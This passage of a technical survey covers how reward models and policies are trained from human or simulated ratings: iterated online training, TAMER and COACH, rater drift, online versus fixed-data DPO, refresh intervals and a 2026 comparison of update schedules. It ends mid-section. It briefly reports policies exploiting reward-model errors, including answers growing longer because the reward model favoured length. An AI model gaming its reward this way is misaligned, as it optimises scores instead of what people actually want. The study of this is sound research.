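The team had noticed that their reward models were less reliable for high-scoring replies. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the models. At first, both models showed similar improvement in the policy. After about 150,000 training samples, the model used for training scored the policy higher than the other model did, because the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to one half of the data.

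Bai and colleagues gave three reasons why accuracy falls at the top of the range: few of their comparisons involved excellent replies, good replies are harder to tell apart, and two replies with high scores tend to have similar scores. Collecting more ratings can make up for the lack of data but won't solve the other two problems.

Their remedy was to let crowdworkers talk to the best policy so far, whose replies should score near the top. They called the method "iterated online" training, but they restarted training in each round. They pooled the new comparisons with all the old ones, fitted new reward models and trained new policies from the same starting model. The paper does not compare this with continuing to train the previous round's models, which other researchers tested later.

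The team ended up with three sets of comparisons of helpfulness:

| Source of the replies | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 |
| The starting model, usually with a reward model picking the best of 16 replies | 52,000 |
| A series of trained policies, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 |

Anthropic collected about 4,400 comparisons per weekly update, not much more than the labels Ziegler and colleagues collected between refits of their reward model, which numbered at most roughly 3,000. Unlike Ziegler and colleagues, Anthropic kept everything else fixed while people rated and trained each policy from scratch.

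Training makes a policy's replies less varied, and Bai and colleagues worried that the new comparisons would all look alike. They therefore showed crowdworkers replies from several policies at once, including ones from earlier rounds and from different points in the same training run. The two replies in a comparison could come from different models. As with the mixed pairs in the worked example, this added variety, but the replies were no longer strictly on-policy.

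Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained on all three sets to those trained without the weekly data. But the newer policies had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, so the team trained two more policies with identical settings and the same total number of comparisons. One learned from the 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's replies, and the other from about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sets. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

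This is good evidence that a model can learn more from 44,000 comparisons if they include better replies. It is weaker evidence for updating the policy every week, because only a third of the mixture came from trained policies. Another third came from the starting model, with a reward model choosing the best of its replies. This selection changes which outputs people rate but needs no policy training. It could account for some, perhaps much, of the gain, and the paper doesn't compare equal-sized sets of selected replies and replies from trained policies. Bai and colleagues expected trained policies to work better in the long run because the replies from those policies scored higher.

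Some of the mixture's advantage could also come from better judgement by the raters. Bai and colleagues thought that the crowdworkers had probably improved during the project, and the comparisons of the starting model's replies were the earliest. The team also trained the two policies on partly different prompts, because it took some of the prompts from the conversations in each dataset. Both policies were trained once from the same starting model, so the test does not compare keeping the weights with resetting them.

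Even with fresh ratings, the reward model was more accurate on some kinds of replies than on others. The final one, fitted to all three sets, predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between the starting model's replies, 70% for the best-of-16 replies and 67% for the trained policies' replies. Some decline would be expected if good replies are hard to tell apart. But the reward model also wrongly predicted how much crowdworkers would like the newest policies. The KL penalty could have done little about this, because the team had set it so low that they thought it might be unnecessary.

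Later that year, DeepMind researchers applied the same cycle to an agent that follows spoken or typed instructions in a simulated room. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of the cycle for a tower-building task. The first round began with 55,000 episodes of people interacting with the agent. In the second round the researchers added new feedback to the old, updated the reward model and trained a new agent. They left open how best to interleave training with human interaction.

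## People rating an agent in real time, and how old ratings change their meaning

In the experiments above, people chose between finished clips or responses. In other research, mostly on games and robots, a person watches an agent act and presses a button for "good" or "bad" while watching. If people judge an action against how the agent usually behaves, the same button press can mean different things as the agent's behavior changes. A developer who saves up ratings and retrains on all of them may then be combining ratings made on different scales.

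### Learning from button presses

The best-known early method is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone describe in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). A TAMER agent ignores the game's own score and learns only from the trainer. It fits a reward model that predicts the trainer's signal for each action, and repeats the same loop at every time step:

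1. Add up the trainer's button presses since the last step, counting "good" as positive and "bad" as negative. Call the total h.
2. If h is not zero, calculate the error, which is h minus the model's prediction for the action just taken. Change each weight by step size × error × the matching feature of the action.
3. Predict the trainer's signal for every action now available, and take the action with the highest prediction.

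The agent doesn't update its model when the trainer gives no rating, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied and have stopped rating. It also doesn't plan ahead, because Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer who presses "good" has already thought about where the action will lead.

People take at least 0.2 seconds to react, so in fast tasks each rating has to be matched to earlier actions. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone therefore divided each rating among the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, or about three actions.

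TAMER trains its model incrementally, using each rating once and never resetting the weights, and the agent's behavior changes as soon as the model does. Nine people trained it to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared an average of 66 lines. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and had learned almost nothing after the first hundred. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extends the method to neural networks that learn from a game's screen images. Nine trainers each gave an agent 15 minutes of feedback on a bowling video game, and every agent then played at least as well as its trainer did on average.

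In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) suspected that ratings would drift because trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. They concluded that the model should update incrementally and give recent ratings more weight, but they had not tested this themselves.

### Rating an action against the agent's usual behaviour

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's ratings depend on how the agent behaved earlier. Paid online workers each trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares, and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The researchers had programmed all the dog's moves in advance. Only the first two attempts differed between groups. On the third, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest.

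| Dog's first two attempts | Mean rating of first step on third attempt | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (crossed the forbidden squares) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright (took the detour) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (took the shortest permitted route) | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse praised the same step that people who hadn't criticized. Tiredness could explain why trainers give less praise over time, which earlier researchers had noticed, but it can't easily explain a change from praise to criticism in a session of three short attempts.

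MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that a rating estimates the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is how well the agent will do if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions it might take in that situation, weighted by how often it takes each one. A positive advantage means the action is better than what the agent usually does there.

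The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that repeats its usual step has an advantage of zero, but people rated that step −18 on average. A dog that gets worse should receive the lowest ratings, but its average was slightly higher than that of the dog repeating its usual step. This difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps people were annoyed with a dog that had ignored their feedback twice.

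Their learning method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no reward model. It adjusts the policy's weights θ directly after each rating f:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the policy's probability of taking the action, ∇π(s, a) is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest, and α is the step size. A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a zero leaves its probability unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions being rated more often.

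Suppose that crossing the forbidden squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the short route 10. The dog currently crosses the squares 80% of the time and takes the detour 20% of the time, so the average value of its choices is 1.2. If it takes the detour, a trainer who rates by advantage gives a rating of 6 − 1.2 = 4.8. With a separate adjustable weight for each route and α at 0.1, this rating raises the detour's probability from 20% to 35%.

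Later, the dog takes the detour 99% of the time, so its average is 5.94. The detour now earns only 0.06, so the update changes almost nothing, and the trainer can stop giving praise without the dog unlearning the route. If the dog then discovers the short route and takes it 90% of the time and the detour 10%, its average rises to 9.6 and the detour earns −3.6.

### What happens when old ratings are pooled

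Now suppose a developer keeps all the ratings and retrains a reward model on them from scratch. The trainer rates each route as often as the dog takes it:

| Stage | Dog's usual behaviour | Ratings | Score for detour | Score for short route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% crossing, 20% detour | 40 | +4.8 | none |
| Middle | 80% detour, 20% short route | 10 | −0.8 | +3.2 |
| Late | 10% detour, 90% short route | 10 | −3.6 | +0.4 |

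A model that treats all 60 ratings as if they were on the same scale learns the average rating for each route. The detour averages 1.7 and the short route 0.9, so the retrained dog goes back to the detour. The short route has a lower average because the dog mostly took it after the trainer had raised the standards.

An incremental model that moves each score a fifth of the way towards every new rating ends with −0.7 for the detour and 0.5 for the short route. It correctly ranks the short route higher because the early praise counts for less by then. Knox and Stone wanted this recency weighting.

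Pooling can work when there are fewer early ratings. With ten instead of forty, the averages are about 0 and 0.9, and the retrained dog picks the short route. A developer could also restart using only the last 20 ratings, which again gives the right order. But none of those ratings cover the dog crossing the forbidden squares, so the new model would have no evidence that crossing them is bad. A model that keeps its weights retains some of that knowledge without the old ratings.

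Keeping the weights isn't enough if the algorithm interprets the ratings incorrectly. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small wheeled robot running TAMER. They trained it to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid presses that added up to a large rating, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it with a single press, and it drove forward. One press was a smaller reward than the model had predicted, so TAMER lowered the score for staying still below the score for moving forward. Under COACH, by contrast, any praise makes an action more likely.

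COACH learned five behaviours on this robot in under two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the researchers and knew what kind of feedback suited the method. The team also ran simulations in which a program gave the ratings. When the program rated by advantage, the kind of rating COACH was designed for, COACH did best, and 29% of the TAMER runs made no progress in 100 attempts. When the program rated each action on a fixed scale, the kind of rating TAMER was designed for, TAMER did slightly better than COACH.

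Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH gives early and late decisions equal weight even when quick rewards count for more than delayed ones, so it can settle on the wrong policy. They proposed a corrected version and proved that it converges, though not necessarily to the best policy, whether trainers rate actions by immediate reward, correctness, or advantage. Covering all three is useful because nobody knows in advance how a particular trainer will rate.

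COACH depends heavily on using each rating promptly. The version used on the robot matched each rating to what the robot had been doing 0.2 seconds earlier. If a developer replayed the early +4.8 after the dog had mastered the short route, the update would push the dog back towards the detour. COACH therefore can't safely train on its old ratings several times, whereas Christiano and colleagues' reward model did so with its comparisons.

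Clicks and acceptances in commercial products are single ratings too, so they may drift in the same way. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts MacGlashan and colleagues' finding for human trainers and treats its extension to other signals as possible but not yet established.

### Turning scores into comparisons

The comparisons used to train language models are much less exposed to this problem. If a person judges two actions against the same baseline V, the baseline cancels:

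(Q₁ − V) − (Q₂ − V) = Q₁ − Q₂

In the dog example, the short route beats the detour by 4 points in both the middle stage (3.2 against −0.8) and the late stage (0.4 against −3.6), even though both ratings fall. A developer can therefore pool old and new comparisons and retrain from scratch without mixing scales, as long as only the baseline has moved.

Comparisons can still go out of date if people start to want something different. A rater might at first prefer a robot that explores, and later prefer one that goes straight to its target. Bıyık notes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that people's preferences change as they interact with a system, and describes a method for learning how those preferences change by presenting a series of choices, each following from the last.

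Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, tested whether live scores work better when converted into comparisons. Their data came from 50 people who had guided agents in an earlier project, GUIDE. The raters watched an agent play bowling for five minutes, and a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek for ten minutes each, continuously giving scores between −1 and 1. GUIDE had fitted a reward model directly to each person's scores so that the agent could keep training after the person left.

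Pref-GUIDE compares only clips that a person scored within the same five seconds. Each five-second window contains ten clips, which make 45 pairs, and the clip with the higher score in each pair is treated as preferred. If the two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. A ten-minute session gives about 1,200 scores and nearly 11,000 different pairs, but the pairs add no information to the scores. Ji and Chen then fitted a reward model to all of a person's pairs and used it to train the agent for another 15 minutes in bowling or 50 minutes in the other games.

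For the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, agents trained on comparisons did better than GUIDE's in all three games. Across all 50 people, they did slightly worse in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen blamed careless or inconsistent raters, because a reward model trained on one person's choices also learns that person's errors. In a second version, all 50 reward models voted on every pair, and a final model learned from the share of votes each clip received. This version did best in every game, and in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek it also beat a reward formula written by experts.

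Ji and Chen believe that raters' standards drift during a session, but their direct evidence is weak. They plotted clips by visual similarity and found that similar clips often had very different ratings. The plot doesn't show when people gave the ratings, so lapses of attention could produce the same pattern. People can be inconsistent even when no agent is learning. In a 2026 study, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people rated a fixed set of clips and often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar task scores. The researchers thought these people might care about things the task score left out.

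A further test by Ji and Chen is more convincing. When they removed the five-second limit and compared clips from any part of the session, the agents did worse. If noise had been the only problem with the scores, clips several minutes apart should have been about as easy to compare as neighbouring ones. The result suggests that people rate more consistently over a few seconds than over a whole session, whether because the agent improved or because the raters got tired.

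The experiment also weakens the case for using incremental training to handle drift. Pref-GUIDE fits its reward model after all the ratings have been collected, using early and late comparisons together, and still does better than a model fitted to the raw scores. But Ji and Chen didn't compare it with a model that learned from each score as it arrived.

Another solution is to keep the scores and estimate how the baseline moved. The developer fits each rating as

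rating = value of the action − baseline at that time

In the dog example, this recovers the true gaps between all three routes from the same 60 ratings that produced errors in the pooled model. It works because the detour appears in every stage, which links the rating scales. If the dog had never repeated an old route, there would be no way to tell whether a lower rating meant a worse route or a stricter trainer. Real agents rarely repeat a situation exactly, so the model would need a way to measure which situations are similar enough to link.

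### Recent work with robots

Researchers still rarely measure how trainers change. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies of robots that learned from real people. They point out that the person and the robot adapt to each other, so the feedback keeps changing. Only four of the studies accounted for people's experience or learning, and half of the 20 were pilots with fewer than 25 participants.

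Coroiu and colleagues also ran a virtual-reality experiment in which people rated how a robot moved around them. Some gave feedback when prompted, and others gave it whenever they wanted. Unprompted feedback more closely matched people's later reports of how safe they had felt. A system that prompts for ratings at fixed times to keep its updates regular may therefore get less accurate ratings.

In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) dealt with outdated feedback on a real robot arm. When the arm was about to do something wrong, a person took over with a hand controller. The system stored the person's action as preferred and the policy's intended action as rejected, then reused these pairs throughout training. A pair could become misleading once the policy no longer made the mistake the person had corrected.

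Mo and colleagues kept old pairs and repeatedly checked whether the person's advice was still useful. For each situation in which the person had intervened, the system drew a new action from the current policy and estimated whether the person's action was still better. The smaller the estimated advantage of the person's action, the less the pair influenced training. On three tasks (pressing a bell, pushing a ball and moving a sandbag), the arm learned faster and needed much less intervention than with earlier methods. Training continued from the policy's existing weights throughout. The check requires the stored situation and the person's action, the current policy and a second network that estimates how good each action is. A developer who restarted the policy could therefore use the check too, but would need a reliable version of the second network.

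## How recent the rated outputs must be

Ratings can also lose value as the model's outputs change. A rater's choice between two responses may still be accurate, but it teaches the model little if the model no longer produces anything like either of them. How fast the outputs change determines whether a developer needs new ratings every few minutes or every few weeks.

Researchers have studied the question mainly by varying the age or origin of the responses a language model learns from. In all the experiments below, software (a larger language model, a reward model, or a program that checks answers) supplied the fresh ratings. Most of the experiments therefore kept the responses fresh without updating the rater, so they could not have corrected the overrated style C in the worked example.

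### Fresh ratings from a larger model

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2. At each step, the policy wrote two responses to each of 128 prompts, a large version of PaLM 2 picked the better one in each pair, and the researchers used DPO to update the policy. The fixed-data policies learned from existing human comparisons, usually of responses written by other models.

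On summaries, the team also tried two relatives of DPO. IPO aims for a set gap between the values of the two responses instead of widening it indefinitely, and SLiC ignores a pair once the gap is wide enough. Human raters then compared the finished policies:

| Task and method | Fresh ratings preferred | Tie | Fixed data preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Summaries, IPO | 65% | 31% | 4% |
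| Summaries, SLiC | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60% | 36% | 4% |

These wins are large, but they are weak evidence about sample efficiency. On summaries, an automatic judge rated the fixed-data policy higher until that policy began to overfit at around step 3,500. The policy with fresh ratings overtook it after about 4,000 steps. By then the large model had judged about 512,000 pairs, compared with a total of 118,000 in Anthropic's three sets of helpfulness comparisons.

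The experiment also changed the rater, so some of the improvement may come from the large model's judgement. In a four-way comparison on summaries, people preferred DPO with fresh ratings 58% of the time, fixed-data DPO 7% of the time, and ordinary RLHF, where a reward model fitted to fixed ratings scores fresh responses, 6% of the time. Fresh responses alone were apparently not enough here, unless the reward model was a worse judge than PaLM 2.

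### The same responses in a different order

A second Google DeepMind team gave both versions the same ratings. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) had a simulated rater, a model with 11 billion parameters, relabel four public sets of comparisons. In the fixed-data version, a policy with 770 million parameters learned directly from those comparisons using IPO. In the online version, a preference model of the same size learned from them, then judged pairs of responses that the policy wrote as it trained, with no further ratings from the simulated rater.

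The online policies generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and their best results were higher on all four datasets, even though the team tried many settings for fixed-data training and only one for online training.

One possible reason is that the online policy sees a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the preference model's judgements. A run of 4,000 steps with 32 prompts each produces 128,000 pairs. Training a new policy on them in the original order repeats the online run, because the policy starts from the same weights and receives the same updates. When the team shuffled the pairs before training, the policy saw the same responses and judgements but did little better than one trained on the original fixed data.

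After shuffling, a policy early in training may get pairs that only a much later version would write, and a well-trained policy may get pairs from the beginning of training. The order evidently mattered because it matched each pair to the policy learning from it. The match did not have to be exact, since performance stayed the same when the team shuffled the data slightly and dropped only once the shuffling became substantial.

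On comparisons from Chat Arena, a public site where people vote on chatbot answers, however, the policy trained on shuffled data came close to the online one. The order also stopped mattering when the team replaced IPO with a simpler method that only makes the winning response more likely. Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, recovered more of the online advantage from shuffled data on two of three tasks. The need for fresh responses therefore comes partly from particular training methods and from using small models.

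Even better responses can be of little use for training a model if they differ too much from its own. Tang and colleagues used the finished online policy to generate both responses in every pair, and the simulated rater judged them. Training the starting model on these pairs barely improved it, although the responses came from a much better model. Pairs worked better when one response came from the starting model and the other from an early stage of the online run. Responses from a different model can also be a poor match. In *CroCo*, a 2026 study of preference tuning across languages, a 9-billion-parameter model gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from another model's responses, whereas training on its own responses helped in 10 of 14 settings.

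Developers who restart in rounds risk a poor fit if they train each new policy directly on the latest policy's responses. In the simplified setting that Kim and colleagues analysed, DPO can fit a policy to those responses equally well from any starting weights. Tang and colleagues found that a real network could not do this with IPO, and suggested that the theory fails because it assumes the data include every possible response. Anthropic's weekly restarts avoided the problem because each new policy trained against a reward model, which scored responses the new policy had written itself.

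### Good at judging, poor at writing

Tang and colleagues also found that fixed-data training makes a policy better at judging responses, although policies are used to write them. A policy trained with DPO or IPO can act as a judge by predicting that people will prefer whichever of two responses training has made more likely relative to the starting model. On the original comparisons, the fixed-data policies reached 60% to 70% accuracy. The online policies scored slightly under 50%, no better than guessing, but wrote better responses. Among the fixed-data policies, accuracy as a judge correlated little with the quality of the responses they wrote.

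The training objective allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two responses. Suppose training lowers the log probability of the winning response by 2 and that of the losing response by 5. The gap has grown by 3 in the winner's favor, so the policy's implied preference for the winner is stronger. But the policy writes the winner 14% as often as before and the loser 0.7% as often. The lost probability has gone to other responses, as in Song and colleagues' three-response example, and these may be worse than both. In the experiments, winning responses from the original comparisons became less likely under every method, and the drop was largest with fixed data.

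Online training limits the damage because the policy soon generates the responses that have gained probability, and the preference model can then reject them. This requires new responses but not necessarily new human ratings, as long as the preference model judges those responses correctly. Tang and colleagues found that the preference model's accuracy fell as the policy's responses moved away from those in the original comparisons.

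### When fresh responses should help at all

Fresh responses help even when nobody adds ratings, which is odd. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to fit it, and using it to score new responses adds none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this argument, proving that fixed-data and online training produce the same policy under ideal conditions.

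The proof relies on DPO treating the policy itself as a reward model. If a separate reward model can represent exactly the same scores as the policy, and training always finds the best solution, then fitting that reward model and finding the best policy for it under a KL penalty gives the same policy as DPO.

Swamy and colleagues compared online DPO with DPO on fixed data by training models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o judging the results. In the online version, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and DPO trained it on the ones that a reward model ranked highest and lowest. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether the team used all the human comparisons or only a small fraction. Some of the gain may come from selection, since the best and worst of 25 summaries should differ more clearly than a random pair.

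To rule out the amount of data as the explanation, the team nearly tripled the number of posts used for online training, which barely helped. They also repeated the experiment with fixed comparisons that came entirely from the starting model. Online DPO on more responses from that model then gave about the same result as DPO on the fixed data, but fresh responses from the DPO-trained policy still led to an improvement.

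They argue that this is because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple judging rule from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best according to some simple rule. Fixed-data training has to directly learn the more complicated rule for writing. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy could pick the best of many summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

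If this is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such cases:

- With summaries of only two words, writing becomes almost as simple as judging. The online advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point.
- With ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that also takes account of word order, as the reward, judging requires knowing the human-written summary, and anyone who knows it can just copy it. Online training gave no improvement.

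Both predictions held, which is good evidence for the explanation, but the explanation doesn't easily account for the shuffling test. Tang and colleagues' shuffled pairs kept the same preference model's judgements, so the data still contained any simple rule that model had learned, yet most of the advantage disappeared. Both explanations could be partly true. The reward model may supply a simpler rule, and DPO-like methods may need responses close to the current policy to use it.

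The argument from information applies only when every judgement comes from the same fixed comparisons. A person who rates a current response adds information, and can tell the developer that the reward model is wrong about that response. Where judging a response is as hard as writing one, new ratings may be the only thing that helps.

### How long a policy can go without a refresh

Even when fresh responses help, generating them after every update is slow. In ordinary online training, generation and training take turns, so the hardware for each sits idle while the other runs. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, ran both at once, training on responses from an earlier version of the policy while the current version generated the next batch. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained about 40% faster this way and performed just as well. Of the methods they tried, online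 DPO was the most robust to old responses, and larger policies were more robust than small ones.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the delay directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO, while a second copy wrote the responses and received the trained weights only after a set number of steps. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. For general instructions, a fixed reward model scored the responses, and DPO used the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the responses on the two instruction benchmarks shown here, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard.

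| Steps between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

In mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing after every step. On AlpacaEval, refreshing every ten steps captured 93% of the difference between never refreshing and refreshing after every step. The ArenaHard results are less clear because they depend on the judge. Refreshing every ten steps captured only 39% of the difference with GPT-4o as judge, but 97% with an older GPT-4 model. Refreshing every five steps scored about as high as refreshing after every step with either judge.

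The instruction task had 1,000 prompts, and training went through them all in 32 steps, so each step used about 31 comparisons. Intervals of roughly 160 and 310 comparisons worked, but an interval of 100 steps, or about 3,100 comparisons, failed. Ziegler and colleagues collected a similar number of labels between refits of their reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues blamed the failure on their settings for this task, so 100 steps may not be a general limit.

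*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the limit varies. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) scores several responses to the same prompt and makes those that beat the group's average more likely. The researchers varied both the refresh interval and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the interval, so a developer who refreshes half as often has to make the updates about half as large. The distance the policy moves between refreshes therefore matters more than the number of steps.

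They also found that smaller updates sometimes only delay a collapse. Among the runs that failed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of steps before the failure. So a short trial can make a long interval look safe when it isn't.

Training on old responses can reduce a model's quality even without a collapse. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that, in tests with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy fell for every algorithm as the number of updates per batch of responses rose from 4 to 16. Accuracy fell even though a statistical check still accepted 80% to 95% of the tokens as consistent with the updated policy.

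Part of the trouble comes from the usual way of correcting for age, which weights each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when it was written. Suppose nine responses have a weight of 0.5 and a tenth has a weight of 10. The effective sample size is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 14.5² / 102.25 ≈ 2.1

The batch of ten then has an effective sample size of only about two, and one response dominates the update. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a falling effective sample size reliably predicts noisy updates. Their method lowers the learning rate when this happens, and it kept training stable with responses 128 steps old.

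### The case for periodic refreshes

If a policy can learn from responses that are dozens of steps old, updating it after every rating should add little, and a developer could get most of the benefit by refreshing it at intervals. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) attributes the harm from very old data mainly to updates that lower the probability of poor responses the policy already rarely produces. The rest of the old data remains useful. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a method designed for old responses matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming with fewer samples, because it could learn from the same responses repeatedly.

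The evidence supports this view for the responses a policy trains on. Refreshing them every five steps worked about as well as refreshing them every step, and slight shuffling did no harm. None of these experiments updated a model after a single rating, but they show no sign that doing so would help.

The evidence is weaker for human ratings. A correct answer to a mathematics problem stays correct however old it is, so the 2026 experiments measure only how well the training method works with old responses. Lanchantin and colleagues used a fixed reward model, which could be wrong. The policy's answers grew longer during training because the reward model scored longer answers higher. Only new ratings would have corrected this, because refreshing the policy more often did not change the reward model.

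A reward model probably goes out of date more slowly than the responses do. Anthropic trained two reward models on separate halves of its data, and they agreed for roughly the first 150,000 samples of policy training. Both halves came from the same source, so the models may have shared some mistakes, and the real limit could be lower. Even so, the result suggests that a developer can have the policy write new responses continuously, which takes no human effort, and collect human ratings less often.

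How long those intervals can be depends on how much the policy changes between refreshes, so an interval that works for one system may not work for another. Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed every few hundred comparisons, which is far more frequent than the weekly deliveries in the contracts Lambert describes. A direct test has to collect new ratings throughout training and use them to update the reward model, as Asghari and colleagues did when they compared schedules.

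## Google DeepMind's 2026 comparison of four schedules

Asghari and colleagues published the most direct test of the schedules in March 2026. Their best incremental method matched fixed-data training on 200,000 choices after fewer than 20,000. It also used more carefully selected response pairs and trained the policy differently, so the tenfold reduction doesn't measure the effect of frequent updates alone.

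### Four methods and one simulated rater

The team started with a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a family of Google models. They drew 202,000 different prompts from a collection that Google uses internally for post-training. The prompts ranged from coding and science to summarising and brainstorming. The team trained on 200,000 of them, used 1,000 to choose settings, and kept the last 1,000 for the final evaluation.

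During rating collection, the policy picked each token at random from its five most likely options, so two responses to the same prompt would usually differ. The simulated rater scored both responses, and a program then picked the winner at random, using probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula. The lower-scoring response therefore sometimes won, as it might in a group of people who disagree.

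For the evaluation, the trained policy and the starting model each answered the 1,000 unused prompts, always picking the most likely token. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated rater prefers the trained policy's answer. A policy that has learned nothing scores 50%.

All four methods handled ratings in batches of 64, and the restarting method began again every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices.

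| | Fixed data | Restarting in rounds | Incremental | Incremental with pair selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that the rater sees | Starting model's | Latest policy's, new every 25,600 choices | Current policy's, new every 64 choices | Current policy's, new every 64 choices |
| Pair sent to the rater | Random | Random | Random | Most disputed of 120 |
| Reward model | Fit once | Refit from its initial weights each round | Adjust every 64 choices | Adjust every 64 choices |
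| Policy training | One step per batch | One step per batch so far, repeated each round | Two steps per batch | Two steps per batch |
| Pairs that train the policy | Random | Random | Rated pair, plus the best- and worst-scoring responses | Rated pair, plus the best- and worst-scoring responses |
| Nudge added to the signal | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### How a choice changes the two models

The reward model was, as usual, a copy of the starting model with a new output component, or head. After the rater chose Y over Y', the team moved the reward model's weights in the direction

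(1 − P) × (∇r(Y) − ∇r(Y'))

where P is the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice and ∇r is the direction that raises a response's score fastest. This is the rule from the worked example, applied to all the weights at once.

The policy then learned from the reward model's predictions. For a response Y paired with Y', the change in its weights was

(P(Y beats Y') − ½) × ∇ ln π(Y) + β × (pull towards the anchor)

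where ∇ ln π(Y) is the direction that makes Y more likely. If Y has a 73% chance of beating Y', its signal is +0.23. The team used each pair in both orders, so Y' received −0.23. The signal can never exceed 0.5, which limits the damage from an absurdly high score. A response that leads by 4 points gets a signal of 0.48, and one that leads by 10 points gets hardly any more.

The anchor is a moving average of the policy's own recent weights:

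new anchor = η × old anchor + (1 − η) × new weights

With η at 0.99, for example, the anchor would mostly reflect the last hundred or so updates. The penalty therefore limits how quickly the policy changes, but not how far it eventually moves from the starting model. As Kim and colleagues warned, one mistaken score can push the policy again and again when the reference moves. Incremental training can correct the score with new ratings, but fixed-data training can't. To protect fixed-data training, the team instead saved the policy every 160 batches and kept the version that did best on the prompts reserved for choosing settings.

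The incremental methods also trained the policy much more for each rating. The policy generated 16 responses to each of the 64 prompts in a batch, then learned from the rated pair and from the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest. It took a second step on 64 more prompts, all unrated, using the best and worst two of 16 responses to each. For every 64 ratings, the policy generated 2,048 responses and took two steps, compared with 256 responses and one step in fixed-data training.

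Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the rater's choices, without a reward model, as online DPO does. Their best attempt did somewhat better than fixed-data training but much worse than incremental training with a reward model. This may be because a direct method learns only from the pairs the rater sees, while a reward model can apply what it has learned to thousands of other responses.

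### The affirmative nudge

Earlier versions of incremental training improved for a while and then got much worse, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". A developer can go back to a policy saved before the fall, or delay the fall by making smaller updates. In the team's tests, both remedies gave a worse policy than their own solution, which was to add a small positive constant ε to every signal:

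P(Y beats Y') − ½ + ε

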